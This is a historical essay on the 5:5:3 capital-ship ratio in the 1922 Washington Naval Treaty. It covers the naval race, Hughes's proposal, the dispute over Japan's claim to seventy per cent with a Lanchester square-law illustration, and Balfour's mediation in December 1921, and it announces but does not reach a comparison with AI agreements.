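# The 5:5:3 Capital-Ship Ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and Fixed Ratios as a Model for AI Agreements

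## The naval race among Britain, the United States and Japan before 1921

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 ended a shipbuilding race among Britain, the United States and Japan that had begun in the middle of the First World War, which the three countries fought on the same side. The treaty limited the battle fleets of the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It set the limits for the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3, allowing Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan accepted the lower limit and stayed in the treaty until it gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Weaker parties rarely accept an unequal balance in arms control, and some writers now see the treaty as a model for agreements on artificial intelligence.

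### Capital ships and tonnage

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser. Both carried the heaviest guns afloat, but the battlecruiser gave up some armour for speed. The treaty text, printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, classes any warship built after 1922, other than an aircraft carrier, as a capital ship if it exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun above 8 inches in calibre. Existing capital ships were far larger than that threshold. The American battleship Maryland displaced 32,600 tons and the British battlecruiser Hood 41,200.

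Admirals in all three countries expected one great battle between capital ships to decide a naval war. They took this idea largely from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American officer whose books on sea power Japanese officers read as closely as Americans did. Vice-Admiral Osmond Brock, deputy chief of the British naval staff, thought that if the Americans had capital ships and Britain had none, America would win, whatever other ships either side had. Navies therefore ranked one another by their battle fleets, and the easiest way to measure a battle fleet was to add up its tonnage, meaning the displacement, or weight, of its ships in tons of 2,240 pounds. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, gave another reason for comparing battleships in the speech printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. His naval advisers had told him that cruisers,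 destroyers and submarines should be kept in reasonable proportion to the battleships, so the battleship figure could fairly represent the whole navy. Tonnage was still a crude measure, because it counted a ton of the old Delaware the same as a ton of the new Maryland.

These ships took years to build. Congress authorised sixteen of them in August 1916, and the navy had finished only one when the conference opened in November 1921. The war explains part of that delay, but even the treaty's replacement rules, written for peacetime, allow about three years from keel-laying to completion. The ships were also expensive. By Hughes's account, the United States had spent over $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships, an average of $22 million each.

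A government could not easily build a capital ship in secret, because the legislature had to vote the money and the hull then sat in a shipyard for years. Hughes could name Japan's unfinished battleships, as well as two battlecruisers, the Atago and the Takao, for which the Japanese yards had so far only collected material.

### Three building programmes

The American programme set the pace. President Woodrow Wilson at first asked Congress for modest yearly additions to the fleet. In the summer of 1915, after a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania and while the British blockade was holding up American trade, he told his navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, to prepare a larger programme. The navy's advisory General Board proposed ten battleships, six battlecruisers and well over a hundred smaller vessels, to be built in five years for about $500 million.

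The House of Representatives cut this to one year's work, with five battlecruisers and no battleships. The British and German fleets then fought at Jutland on 31 May and 1 June 1916, and several British battlecruisers sank. Many senators concluded that the heavily armoured battleship was still the most important ship in a navy. They restored the ten battleships and shortened the programme from five years to three. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'*, follows the debate speech by speech and doubts that anyone can tell how far Jutland changed the result rather than supplied arguments for it. Wilson signed the bill on 29 August 1916. It provided for 157 vessels, and Svonavec, in *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives*, puts the cost of the three-year programme at over $500 million.

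American politicians disagreed about what the fleet was for. Wilson told a crowd in St Louis that the navy ought to be "incomparably the greatest" in the world, then took it back when the chairman of the Senate's naval committee wrote to ask what he meant. Most senators who spoke wanted second place, behind Britain. Robert La Follette of Wisconsin, who voted against the bill, told them they were voting for first place, since Britain would have no reason to keep up its wartime fleet once Germany was beaten.

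After the United States entered the war in April 1917, its shipyards switched to building destroyers and other anti-submarine craft. In December 1918 Wilson asked Congress to finish the 1916 programme and add a second one like it. At the Paris peace conference he used the prospect of this second fleet to press his allies to accept the covenant of the League of Nations. The British resented this, and at a meeting in March 1919 Admiral William Benson, the American chief of naval operations, told Britain's naval minister that the two countries would go to war if the British kept to their position. Calmer negotiators settled the dispute in April. Britain would support a mention in the League covenant of the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the western hemisphere. In return, Wilson would consider suspending the second programme and postponing any ships not yet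 begun.

The second programme went no further, but the first continued. An act of 8 July 1919 removed its time limit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938), and by 1921 all sixteen of its capital ships were either complete or under construction.

Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, traces the idea to 1907, when the Japanese navy also chose the United States as its hypothetical enemy and decided that it needed at least seventy per cent of American naval strength. American building led Japan to order the ships, and in 1920 the Diet, Japan's parliament, authorised those needed to complete the fleet.

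The American and Japanese navies each had a war plan that justified the other's. Under the American Orange Plan, the battle fleet would cross the Pacific and defeat Japan by blockade. The Japanese meant to take the American base in the Philippines and then destroy the American fleet as it arrived, much as they had destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. By October 1920 Tokyo had a copy of a confidential American paper on the trans-Pacific offensive.

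Britain came out of the war with the largest navy in the world, but many of its ships were ageing. It had cancelled three sister ships of the Hood, hoping the Americans would slow down too. Lord Grey, ambassador in Washington in late 1919, was sure that modest British spending would set an example there, but it did not. Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded at Jutland, was by then recommending twelve new capital ships to keep up with the United States. He also wanted a fleet of sixteen stationed in the Pacific, at a running cost of £14 million a year.

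Over the winter of 1920–21 the British cabinet reluctantly concluded that the country would have to compete. Britain planned four G3 battlecruisers and four N3 battleships, both new designs, but ordered only the G3s. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes four large ships of a new type, embodying the lessons of Jutland, none of which Britain laid down. The American proposal of November 1921 calls them the "new Hoods" and gives their combined tonnage as 172,000.

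### Why each government wanted relief

The United States could best afford the race, but opposition to it began in Congress. In December 1920 William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to agree on large cuts in naval spending and building. Borah had supported the 1916 programme because he feared a weak navy would invite war. He had since led the fight to keep the United States out of the League of Nations. President Wilson argued that a country outside the League would have to arm itself heavily, and Borah wanted to prove him wrong.

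The resolution also addressed a Japanese complaint. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) pointed out that Japan had declined to be bound by the League's disarmament plans while the United States, outside the League, proposed to double its naval appropriations. Meanwhile, Daniels was begging a House committee to beware of any "naval holiday", or pause in building.

The Senate's foreign relations committee approved a version of Borah's proposal in January 1921 that called for a three-power treaty to reduce naval programmes over five years, according to the Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). By the end of May the full Senate had passed the measure unanimously, and Hansard (1921) records a member of the House of Commons asking the prime minister whether he had noticed this. The House of Representatives then passed it by 330 votes to 4, according to a press cable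 preserved in Papers Past.

President Warren Harding, who took office in March 1921, was converted to naval disarmament late, if he was converted at all. After his election he had called for "a big navy", and he at first meant to finish the 1916 ships. A month before the conference he told a friendly journalist that he would speak sweetly to the other powers, and that if they refused, the United States would go all out in the race. An offer to disarm suited him even if Britain or Japan refused it, because a refusal would have helped him get the building programme through Congress.

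Britain's trouble was money. Its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. It also owed a large war debt to the United States, which could respond to a naval challenge by demanding harsher repayment. Newspapers that normally backed the navy were attacking the battleship as a waste. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, hated the idea of American dominance at sea, but he told his colleagues in December 1920 that a decision to compete would be the biggest since 1914. The Admiralty itself projected that the United States would stay ahead in an all-out contest. Admiral David Beatty, who as First Sea Lord was the navy's professional head, said he would resign rather than surrender supremacy to the United States.

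Japan felt the strain most. Its naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, which The National Interest gives as almost a third of all national spending. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), written by an American critic of the treaties, puts the burden at nearly half of national revenue, compared with less than a tenth for the United States. The lower figure for Japan is safer, because the critic was arguing a case and measured the share against revenue rather than spending. Japan's economy also contracted by more than 8 per cent in 1921, and the government was looking to Wall Street for loans.

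Historians disagree about whether the race would have ended without the treaty. Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* that it would have, because no legislature was going to pay for these fleets, and that the treaty may therefore have been irrelevant. John Maurer disagrees in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, citing what the three governments expected on the eve of the conference. The American General Board insisted on finishing the 1916 ships. The British were resigned to building between eight and twelve. The Japanese navy had options ranging from a complete halt to the full eight-eight fleet. An agreed build-up looked more likely than deep cuts. Maurer's case is stronger on what the governments intended, but naval plans still needed funding, and a vote of 330 to 4 suggests that the American programme was less secure than the General Board believed.

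### The Anglo-Japanese Alliance

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. With Japan friendly, the Royal Navy did not need to keep a battle fleet in the Pacific, which saved Britain money. By 1921 the alliance was close to expiring, and the British government had to decide whether to renew it.

The United States wanted the Anglo-Japanese alliance ended. If the United States and Japan went to war, Britain might be obliged to side with Japan, or at least be under pressure to favour it, and American planners would then have to account for two fleets. In November 1921 the two allies together had thirty-two modern capital ships and the United States had eighteen. Few Americans thought a war with Britain likely, and one senator had argued in 1916 that the alliance made war with Japan impossible because war with Britain was unthinkable. But a limit on the American fleet would be hard to accept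 while its two nearest rivals were formally allied.

Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, describes Britain's dilemma between alignment with America and alliance with Japan. Renewing the alliance would offend the United States, which held Britain's debts and could outbuild its navy. If Britain let the alliance lapse, it would have to defend its eastern empire without Japanese help, and Jellicoe had already shown what that might require. When the empire's prime ministers met in London in June and July 1921, Jan Smuts of South Africa pressed for close cooperation with the United States.

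### The fleets in autumn 1921

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, chaired it and had drawn up the American plan in secret. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, led the British delegation. Japan's chief delegate was Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, who had designed the eight-eight fleet but later concluded that Japan could not pay for it. His chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation), wanted the strongest fleet Japan could get.

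Kato Tomosaburo and Kato Kanji both recognized America's enormous industrial strength but disagreed about what Japan should do. Kato Tomosaburo concluded that Japan would lose any naval race and should avoid war with the United States. Kato Kanji reasoned that Japan needed its ships before a war began, because the United States could turn its factories to warships once fighting started and Japan could not.

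The table lists the fleets as counted in the American proposal. "Modern" ships are those each navy would have kept under the proposal, and "older" ships are those it would have scrapped, though a few of the older British ships were already gone. A week later, The Spectator (1921) printed the same numbers of ships to be kept.

| Power | Modern ships in service | Older ships | New ships begun or ordered | Tonnage of the new ships when complete |
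|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 15 | 15 | 618,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 19 | 4 | 172,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 10 | 7 | 289,100 |

Japan had planned eight more ships but had not started work on them. The fifteen American hulls averaged 41,200 tons, the size of the Hood, Britain's only ship of that size. Together, the fifteen American ships would have outweighed the eighteen modern ships the United States already had in service.

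## The American proposal and Japan's claim to seventy per cent

Hughes opened the bargaining at the conference's first session, on 12 November 1921, with a plan that named which ships the three largest navies should keep and which they should scrap. The admirals at the conference had no warning of it. The Associated Press (1921), reporting from Washington that day, called the plan more drastic than the keenest advocates of disarmament had dared to hope.

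### What Hughes proposed

Hughes began with the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, which had discussed limits on armaments but produced only resolutions. He said that governments already knew the essential facts and that more inquiry would only postpone a decision. He also refused to wait for a settlement of the political disputes in East Asia, which the conference would take up separately.

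His case against half-measures, in the speech printed in Harding and Hughes, was that one building programme leads to another. If the powers agreed only on how to compete, each new ship would still give a rival grounds for building its own. He wanted them to stop at once. No navy would stop alone, so he needed a division of the sacrifice that all three could accept as fair, and he based it on four principles:

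1. The powers should abandon all their capital-ship building programmes, including ships they had only planned.
2. They should reduce their fleets further by scrapping certain older ships.
3. They should have regard, in general, to the existing naval strength of the powers concerned.
4. They should measure naval strength by capital-ship tonnage and allow auxiliary ships in proportion to it.

Under the plan the three navies would give up all their new capital ships and scrap their older ones. Counting unfinished ships at their completed weight, the United States would lose 845,740 tons, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928, for a total of 1,878,043. Newspapers reported the total as sixty-six ships, although the lists in the proposal add up to seventy. The lower count seems to leave out four British battlecruisers that had only been ordered, while the tonnage includes them. In addition to these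 ships, Japan would drop the eight it had not yet started.

Three months after an agreement, the proposal would have left the United States with 500,650 tons of modern ships, Britain with 604,450 and Japan with 299,700. A ten-year naval holiday would follow. After that, the three navies could replace ships that were twenty years old, but no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A press report in Papers Past gives the ceilings for these replacement fleets as 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. The ratio is exactly 5:5:3 only at these ceilings. Britain would have begun the holiday with a fifth more tonnage than the United States and come down to equality as its older ships retired. The final treaty raised all three ceilings by five per cent, which kept the ratio the same.

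Hughes applied the same proportion to the rest of the fleet. Britain and the United States would each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers to Japan's 270,000; 90,000 tons of submarines to Japan's 54,000; and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers to Japan's 48,000. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt commercial ones. He left France and Italy for later, since the war had distorted the size of their navies.

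The plan also had rules against evasion. No party could buy warships abroad, build capital ships for another country or sell its own to another navy. Each government would tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and when it scrapped the old one. Hughes did not propose inspections of shipyards.

### How the Americans reached sixty per cent

The American proposal based Japan's share on existing naval strength. Hughes defended this principle by telling the delegates that one nation is as free to compete as another, and that each may find grounds for building. If the conference tried to weigh those grounds, every claim would invite a counterclaim. The existing fleets offered a starting point that no government had to justify.

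When the State Department asked the American navy for a plan, the navy's General Board considered the wars it might have to fight and asked for a fleet equal to Britain's and double Japan's. If the Anglo-Japanese alliance continued, it wanted a fleet equal to both of theirs together. According to William Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the tonnages in the treaty were about half those the board first recommended. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that President Harding had told his navy secretary he wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country of his honesty, which the board's figures were unlikely to do. Hughes therefore rejected his own navy's argument from needs before Japan presented a similar one.

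Hughes defined existing strength to include unfinished ships in proportion to how much of each had been built. That November, the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* explained to newspaper readers that a ship fifty per cent complete counted for half her size. The rule helped the Americans, who had by far the most unfinished tonnage. Hughes said that some of their fifteen ships were from 60 to more than 80 per cent complete.

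Within a week of the speech, newspapers carried a statement by Kato Tomosaburo asking for slightly more than 60 per cent. Hughes answered it in a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). He wrote that his government had calculated a ratio from the existing fleets and the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than selecting one for Japan. The result, he said, was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and his government had offered 10:6 to be generous.

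Ten days later the Americans outlined their calculations to the press. The Press Association reported that Japan had between 45 and 60 per cent of American strength, depending on the formula, and that American experts thought 50 per cent the more accurate figure. This fifteen-point range was wider than the gap between 60 and 70 per cent that the two governments were arguing about, even though Hughes presented Japan's relative strength as a plain fact about the fleets.

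### How the counting rule changes the answer

The published tonnages show why the results varied so much. The table gives Japan's share of American tonnage under six rules. The fleet totals come from Hughes's proposal. Hughes listed the new battleship Mutsu for scrapping as unfinished, but Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned it. Its weight, 33,800 tons, comes from *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the official report of New Zealand's delegate.

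| What counts | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern ships in service, on Hughes's lists | 500,650 | 299,700 | 59.9% |
| The same, with the Mutsu as a finished ship | 500,650 | 333,500 | 66.6% |
| All ships in service, modern and older | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63.1% |
| The same, with the Mutsu as a finished ship | 728,390 | 493,328 | 67.7% |
| Modern ships, plus all new ships at half weight | 809,650 | 444,250 | 54.9% |
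| Modern ships, plus all new ships at full weight | 1,118,650 | 588,800 | 52.6% |

These shares are approximate. Salmond's weights for the other nine Japanese ships on Hughes's list leave more than 32,000 tons for the old battleship Settsu, nearly the weight of the Mutsu. That cannot be right, so the two men must have used slightly different measures of displacement. Japan would still do best when only finished ships count, even if the shares were off by two or three percentage points.

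The Japanese delegation calculated a ratio of 147:100:70.5 for Britain, the United States and Japan, according to Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Hughes's totals for all ships in service, with the Mutsu added, give a ratio of 139:100:68. The similarity suggests that the Japanese experts counted ships in service and gave the Americans little or no credit for unfinished hulls.

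Hughes's own figure depends on how complete each country's new ships were. If both sides' new ships were half built on average, Japan's share was 54.9 per cent, about midway between 10:5 and 10:6. For it to be 50 per cent, the American ships had to be further along than the Japanese. If the American ships were half built, the Japanese ones would have to be only 36 per cent built. This is plausible, since two of Japan's seven were still piles of material, but Hughes did not give the percentages needed to check it.

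Even the count of modern ships depended on where Hughes drew the line. The oldest American ships he kept were the Delaware and the North Dakota, at 20,000 tons each. If he had scrapped those two as well and left the Japanese list unchanged, Japan's share would have been 65 per cent.

Both counting rules were defensible. Unfinished ships cannot fight, and after the House's lopsided vote for naval reductions, nobody could be sure that Congress would pay to finish these fifteen. Japan therefore had some reason to resent a ratio that gave the United States partial credit for them. The Americans could reply that they were offering to destroy more than twice as much new tonnage as Japan. If those ships earned no credit, the United States would have done better to finish them before negotiating. An agreement that ignores part-built weapons gives every government a reason to delay talks until its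 weapons are ready. On this point the American rule was better, even though it favoured the United States.

Hughes could fairly say that he had calculated Japan's share from existing strength, but Britain's share is harder to explain that way. Britain had 121 per cent of American tonnage in modern ships in service. If the American ships under construction are counted as half built, and the British battlecruisers are left out because no yard had begun them, it had 75 per cent. A suitable choice of completion rates would produce equality, but Hughes more probably chose it for political reasons. The General Board wanted equality with Britain, and the British government preferred a guarantee of equality to a race in which it might finish third.

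### Japan's case from security and geography

When the delegates met again, Kato Tomosaburo praised the American plan and accepted it in principle. The Spectator (1921) reported that Japan would make sweeping reductions but wanted some changes in how tonnage was used to measure naval strength. Kato added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's, and so had never contemplated an offensive war.

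In a press statement a few days later, which Hughes quoted to the ambassador, he explained the changes. Because of its geographical position, Japan thought it fair to have slightly more than 60 per cent in general tonnage. It might also want to come close to the larger navies in strictly defensive types of vessel. Hughes, who had offered Japan 60 per cent of every type, replied that governments could discuss auxiliary ships separately once they had agreed on capital ships.

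Kato's principle was that a country's share should follow its security needs. The best argument for it is that governments keep fleets to protect their countries, and the same tonnage does not protect every country equally. A fleet is worth more near its own dockyards than at the end of an ocean voyage, so two countries on opposite sides of an ocean can both be safe as long as neither has enough ships to cross and win. Shares based on existing fleets may miss this balance, because they depend on how much each country had built when the talks began. In 1921, that depended largely on what each government had ordered during the First World War.

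Many professional officers in all the countries concerned took a similar view. Ernest May notes in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that they criticised the Washington treaties from the beginning for basing fleet sizes on money and domestic politics instead of potential threats. Harding partly accepted the principle in his welcoming speech, just before Hughes presented the plan. He told the delegates that it was only just to recognise "varying needs and peculiar positions", and that they could accomplish nothing by disregarding national apprehensions.

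Britain could also have asked for a larger share because of its geography. Balfour reminded the conference that the British Empire depended entirely on sea communications, whereas America was "impregnable, solid, self-sufficient". According to The Spectator, he then said that the proposed proportion was acceptable anyway. Of the three powers, only Japan asked Hughes to change the figure on grounds of geography.

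Hughes replied in his telegram that raising the ratio "on general assumptions of national needs" would return everyone to competitive building and amount to rejecting the whole proposal. The navies' needs, as each saw them, could not all be met at once. The General Board thought it needed twice Japan's fleet, which would have held Japan to 50 per cent, while the Japanese navy thought it needed 70. The British could have asked for a margin over both to guard their trade routes. One government also cannot check another's stated needs as it can check the size of a battleship, and those estimates tend to rise because it is an admiral's job to imagine possible dangers.

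This is a good argument for having some fixed rule, but a weaker one for the figure of 60 per cent, since the American rule could produce several other figures. American officials also reasoned from needs when it suited them. In 1936, after Japan had demanded a common upper limit for all three navies, an American statement reproduced on ibiblio rejected the idea because of the "difference in relative needs and vulnerability" between the countries. On this view, equal fleets would give Japan superiority in practice. If so, a fair ratio had to take account of geography, and Japan could ask why 60 per cent was the right allowance for it.

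### Where seventy per cent came from

The Japanese navy had adopted the 70 per cent ratio in the national defence policy of 1907, fourteen years before the conference. Sadao Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, explains that the figure rested on one premise, that an attacking fleet crossing the ocean needs at least 50 per cent more strength than the defending fleet.

An American fleet of 10 has the 50 per cent margin it needs over any Japanese fleet smaller than 6.67 (10 ÷ 1.5). The Americans would be only 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 7, which is too little, but 67 per cent stronger than a fleet of 6, and on the Japanese navy's own premise they could then expect to win. Japanese officers described 70 per cent as a strength "insufficient to attack and adequate for defense", and Kato Tomosaburo presented Japan's position to the conference in the same way.

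The thinking behind the premise came from the Naval Staff College in Tokyo. Akiyama Saneyuki was one of its most influential teachers, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* describes his career in detail. Akiyama was in the United States from 1897 to 1899, where Mahan gave him a reading list on naval history. During the war with Spain, he watched the American blockade of Cuba from the staff of the admiral who commanded it. Back in Tokyo, he taught officers to test their plans with model ships on a table, much as the U.S. Naval War College did.

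By 1904 Akiyama had a doctrine for defeating a fleet on its way to Japan. The defenders would wear it down as it approached with repeated attacks by torpedo craft and battleships. His plan for the battle of Tsushima had seven stages. The victory there, over a fleet that had sailed halfway round the world, was impressive evidence that fighting near home was an advantage, but a single battle could not show whether the defender needed 60, 70 or 80 per cent of the attacker's strength.

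Akiyama's colleague Satō Tetsutarō worked on the size of the fleet. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits Satō's circle with the conclusion that sixteen capital ships, the number in the eight-eight plan, would give Japan 70 per cent of the strength of any attacking fleet. The site also gives a second justification for the figure. Before the Panama Canal opened in 1914, tension in the Atlantic allowed the United States to keep only half its fleet in the Pacific. A Japanese fleet 70 per cent the size of the whole American fleet would therefore outnumber the American ships there seven to five.

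The figure also helped the navy justify its requests for ships at home. Asada calls the United States of 1907 a "budgetary enemy", a rival named largely for that purpose. A growing number of Japanese officers came to expect an actual war with America only during the First World War, as the two countries quarrelled over China and Siberia. By then a decade of war games and manoeuvres had made the need for 70 per cent an unquestioned belief, which Asada calls an obsession.

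In July 1921 a naval committee on arms limitation resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent or more of American strength. Kato Tomosaburo, who wanted a free hand in Washington, ignored the resolution. His naval adviser, Kato Kanji, believed that Japan was entitled to equality as a sovereign country and that asking for only 70 per cent was already the greatest concession it could make.

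### The arithmetic of a divided fleet

Ten percentage points may seem a small thing to risk an agreement over. A simple model of combat helps to explain why they mattered, and why a divided enemy was so attractive to the weaker navy. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the model during the First World War. He assumed that every ship on each side can fire at the enemy, so that a fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. Let A and B be the sizes of two fleets of equal quality, and let k be the rate at which one ship destroys enemy ships. Then:

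dA/dt = −kB

dB/dt = −kA

Multiplying the equation for A by A and the equation for B by B makes the right-hand sides identical. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. If A is the larger fleet, it has √(A² − B²) ships left when B has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a fleet's fighting strength grows as the square of its numbers.

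The stronger side's advantage grows during the battle, because each ship it sinks reduces the enemy's fire. In a minute-by-minute example on the reference site NavWeaps, the stronger fleet sinks one enemy ship after 14 minutes and another after 28. It loses its first ship at minute 35, then destroys the remaining enemy ships without losing another.

Suppose the American fleet has a strength of 5 and the Japanese fleet a strength of 3. If they meet in one battle, the Americans win with √(25 − 9) = 4 left. If Japan has 3.5 instead, the Americans still win, with about 3.6 left. Japan loses badly either way, and the extra half unit makes little difference.

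It matters much more if Japan can fight the two American halves of 2.5 one after the other, without repairs or reinforcements in between. Japan then breaks even when the square of its fleet equals the sum of the squares of the two halves, 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5. To break even, Japan needs a fleet of 2.5 × √2, or 3.54, which is 70.7 per cent of the American total.

With a strength of 3.5, Japan wins the opening battle with 2.45 left and meets the remaining American force of 2.5 on nearly equal terms. The Americans win narrowly and finish with 0.5, a tenth of their original fleet. With a strength of 3, Japan has only 1.66 left after the opening battle to face the same American force of 2.5. The Americans then win clearly and finish with 1.87, more than a third of their original fleet.

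The match with 70 per cent is striking, but the example is only an illustration. Asada traces the Japanese figure to the 50 per cent margin, and neither he nor Weapons and Warfare describes anyone deriving it from the square law. The example also assumes that the Americans would let Japan fight their fleet one half at a time. The fleet was divided in peacetime, since the navy had put half of its battleships in a separate Pacific Fleet in 1919 and left the other half in the Atlantic. But the Orange Plan began by assembling the fleet at Hawaii, which the Panama Canal had made much quicker than in 1907. By 1921 Japanese planners could not rely on catching the fleet divided and had to hope that the voyage would weaken it.

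### The cost of crossing the Pacific

American officers expected the same thing. They assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles between it and its main base, according to Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*. Ships would miss maintenance, marine growth on their hulls would slow them, the crews' morale would drop, and the enemy would attack along the way. The planners put the total loss at 30 per cent for a battle in the western Pacific.

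If an American fleet of 10 is reduced by 3 before it meets the Japanese fleet, a ratio of 10:7 becomes 7:7, and a ratio of 10:6 becomes 7:6, which leaves the Americans about 17 per cent stronger. Under the square law, two fleets of 7 would destroy each other, but at 7:6 the American fleet would win with about half of the strength it brought to the battle.

This was only a rule of thumb. As Zimm points out, it was unclear whether each loss applied to the original strength or to what remained. If the losses compounded, the Americans would arrive with 7.3 instead of 7 and have a slight edge even against a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent. The distance was a larger uncertainty. A loss of 30 per cent corresponds to 3,000 nautical miles, but Braisted puts the voyage to the Philippines at 7,000 miles. The estimate makes sense only if the fleet had a working base well out in the Pacific, and in 1919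 the navy could be sure of its supplies only as far as Hawaii. Any new American base further west would have improved the fleet's odds as surely as extra battleships, so Japan had reason to bargain over bases as well as tonnage.

American planners were not confident even with a 10:6 ratio. They considered a margin of 17 per cent barely adequate, and their war games generally showed that a direct advance to the Philippines could end in disaster. Between the wars, the Japanese repeatedly gamed their plan to ambush the American fleet on its way across. Zimm reports that they never located the approaching fleet precisely enough, or soon enough, to concentrate their attacks on it. If the ambush failed, Japan might have been defeated even with a 70 per cent ratio.

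In 1921 the two navies broadly agreed about what it would take to win. Admiral Robert Coontz, the American chief of naval operations, had declared in February 1920 that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for its poor bases in the Pacific. The Japanese had adopted the same 50 per cent margin in 1907, and their naval staff had seen intelligence reports on the American war plans that confirmed the American figure.

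Coontz applied the same proportion to a war with Britain, in which the United States would be the defender. He thought an American fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's could stop the British fleet from using its bases in the western Atlantic. His minimum for American defence was in effect a larger share than Hughes offered Japan.

A superiority of three to two leaves the weaker side with 66.7 per cent of the stronger side's strength. Japan would be above that line at 70 per cent and below it at 60, so neither navy could have the ratio it considered safe without denying the other the same. Kato Kanji said that the two staffs had studied the same problem from the same premises and reached the same conclusions, which was why the Americans insisted on 60 per cent and the Japanese on 70. Under the ceilings Hughes proposed, the difference between the two ratios was 50,000 tons, or about one and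 a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

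## The bargaining from November 1921 to February 1922

In mid-November 1921, Kato Tomosaburo told the press that Japan wanted slightly more than 60 per cent. According to the British records that Capistrano uses, Japanese delegates had privately told the British by 16 November that they could not accept 5:5:3 and needed 5:5:3½, or 70 per cent. Four weeks later Kato settled for 60 per cent. Hughes never moved on the ratio, but he agreed to leave American bases in the western Pacific as they were, and he let Japan keep a battleship that he had wanted to scrap.

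### Deadlock in late November

Hughes first left the arithmetic to a committee of naval experts from the three countries, who could not agree. Japan's chief expert, Kato Kanji, objected to much more than the arithmetic. According to Sadao Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer, Kato Kanji thought the United States was dictating an unequal treaty that would end Japan's naval supremacy in East Asia. He was also bitter that the British had sided with the Americans.

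On 28 November Hughes told Balfour that if Japan kept pressing for 70 per cent, he would call a public session and announce that the United States would not alter the ratio. The galleries had applauded his plan on the opening day, so Japan would have had to reject it before a hostile audience. American officials spoke similarly to reporters the next day, and the Press Association's *Limited Navies* reported that Washington had British support and that Japan would probably accept. On 30 November the Press Association reported a rumour, which it warned readers to treat with caution, that Kato had formally presented his experts' case for 10:10:7.

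Kato did not share his experts' priorities. Asada writes that Hughes's opening speech "dumbfounded" Kato, but that he decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. He also thought American bases in the Philippines and on Guam mattered more to Japan than a small difference in the ratio.

Others in Japan had made the same connection before the conference. In early September, Taranaki Daily News' *Naval Ratio* (1921) carried a report from Tokyo that a "well informed quarter" thought Japan should be content with two ships to America's three, or 67 per cent, but that this depended on what the Americans meant to do at Guam and Manila. Strong fortifications there would practically put the United States on an equal footing in the Far East.

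Kawakami (1922), a journalist who covered the conference for American newspapers, made this point in *Japan's Pacific Policy*. In a dispatch dated 12 November, he asked readers to imagine that Japan owned fortified islands 1,300 nautical miles from the Pacific coast of the United States. He thought American admirals would surely build ships to match, and Guam and the Philippines were about that far from Japan. Kawakami revised his dispatches before publishing them as a book in April 1922, so he may have sharpened this one after he knew the outcome, but the September report shows that the idea predated it.

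He gave another reason for Japanese caution. A country rich in money and raw materials could scrap half a million tons of warships and start building again the next day, but Japan could not. It used about 1.3 million tons of iron and steel a year, and its own ore, including Korea's, yielded only about 160,000 tons of pig iron. When the United States stopped exporting steel in July 1917, Japanese yards had to stop work on nearly all of the 300,000 tons of merchant ships they were building. If the treaty collapsed, equal cuts would therefore hurt Japan more than they hurt the United States.

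### Balfour's mediation on 1 December

Balfour stepped in on 1 December with Hughes's consent. He was well placed to do so because Britain was still Japan's ally and had already accepted the American figures. Britain also had a strong interest in preventing a breakdown of the talks.

Kato told Balfour that he was convinced of the need to limit armaments, but political feeling at home had hardened. He asked whether the British could suggest a way for Japan to accept 5:5:3 "without giving the appearance of having merely yielded" to American pressure. Balfour replied that it would be a disaster for the whole world if the conference broke down over 10 per cent in capital ships. He predicted that the United States would blame Japan and start a huge building programme, which neither the British nor the Japanese navy could match. Japan would also lose the agreement that the powers were negotiating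 to replace the Anglo-Japanese Alliance.

Kato then said that the new Pacific agreement would help him justify a concession. He said Japan would drop its objections to the ratio if the United States left its Pacific fortifications as they were and Japan could keep the battleship Mutsu. The settlement two weeks later had nearly the same terms.

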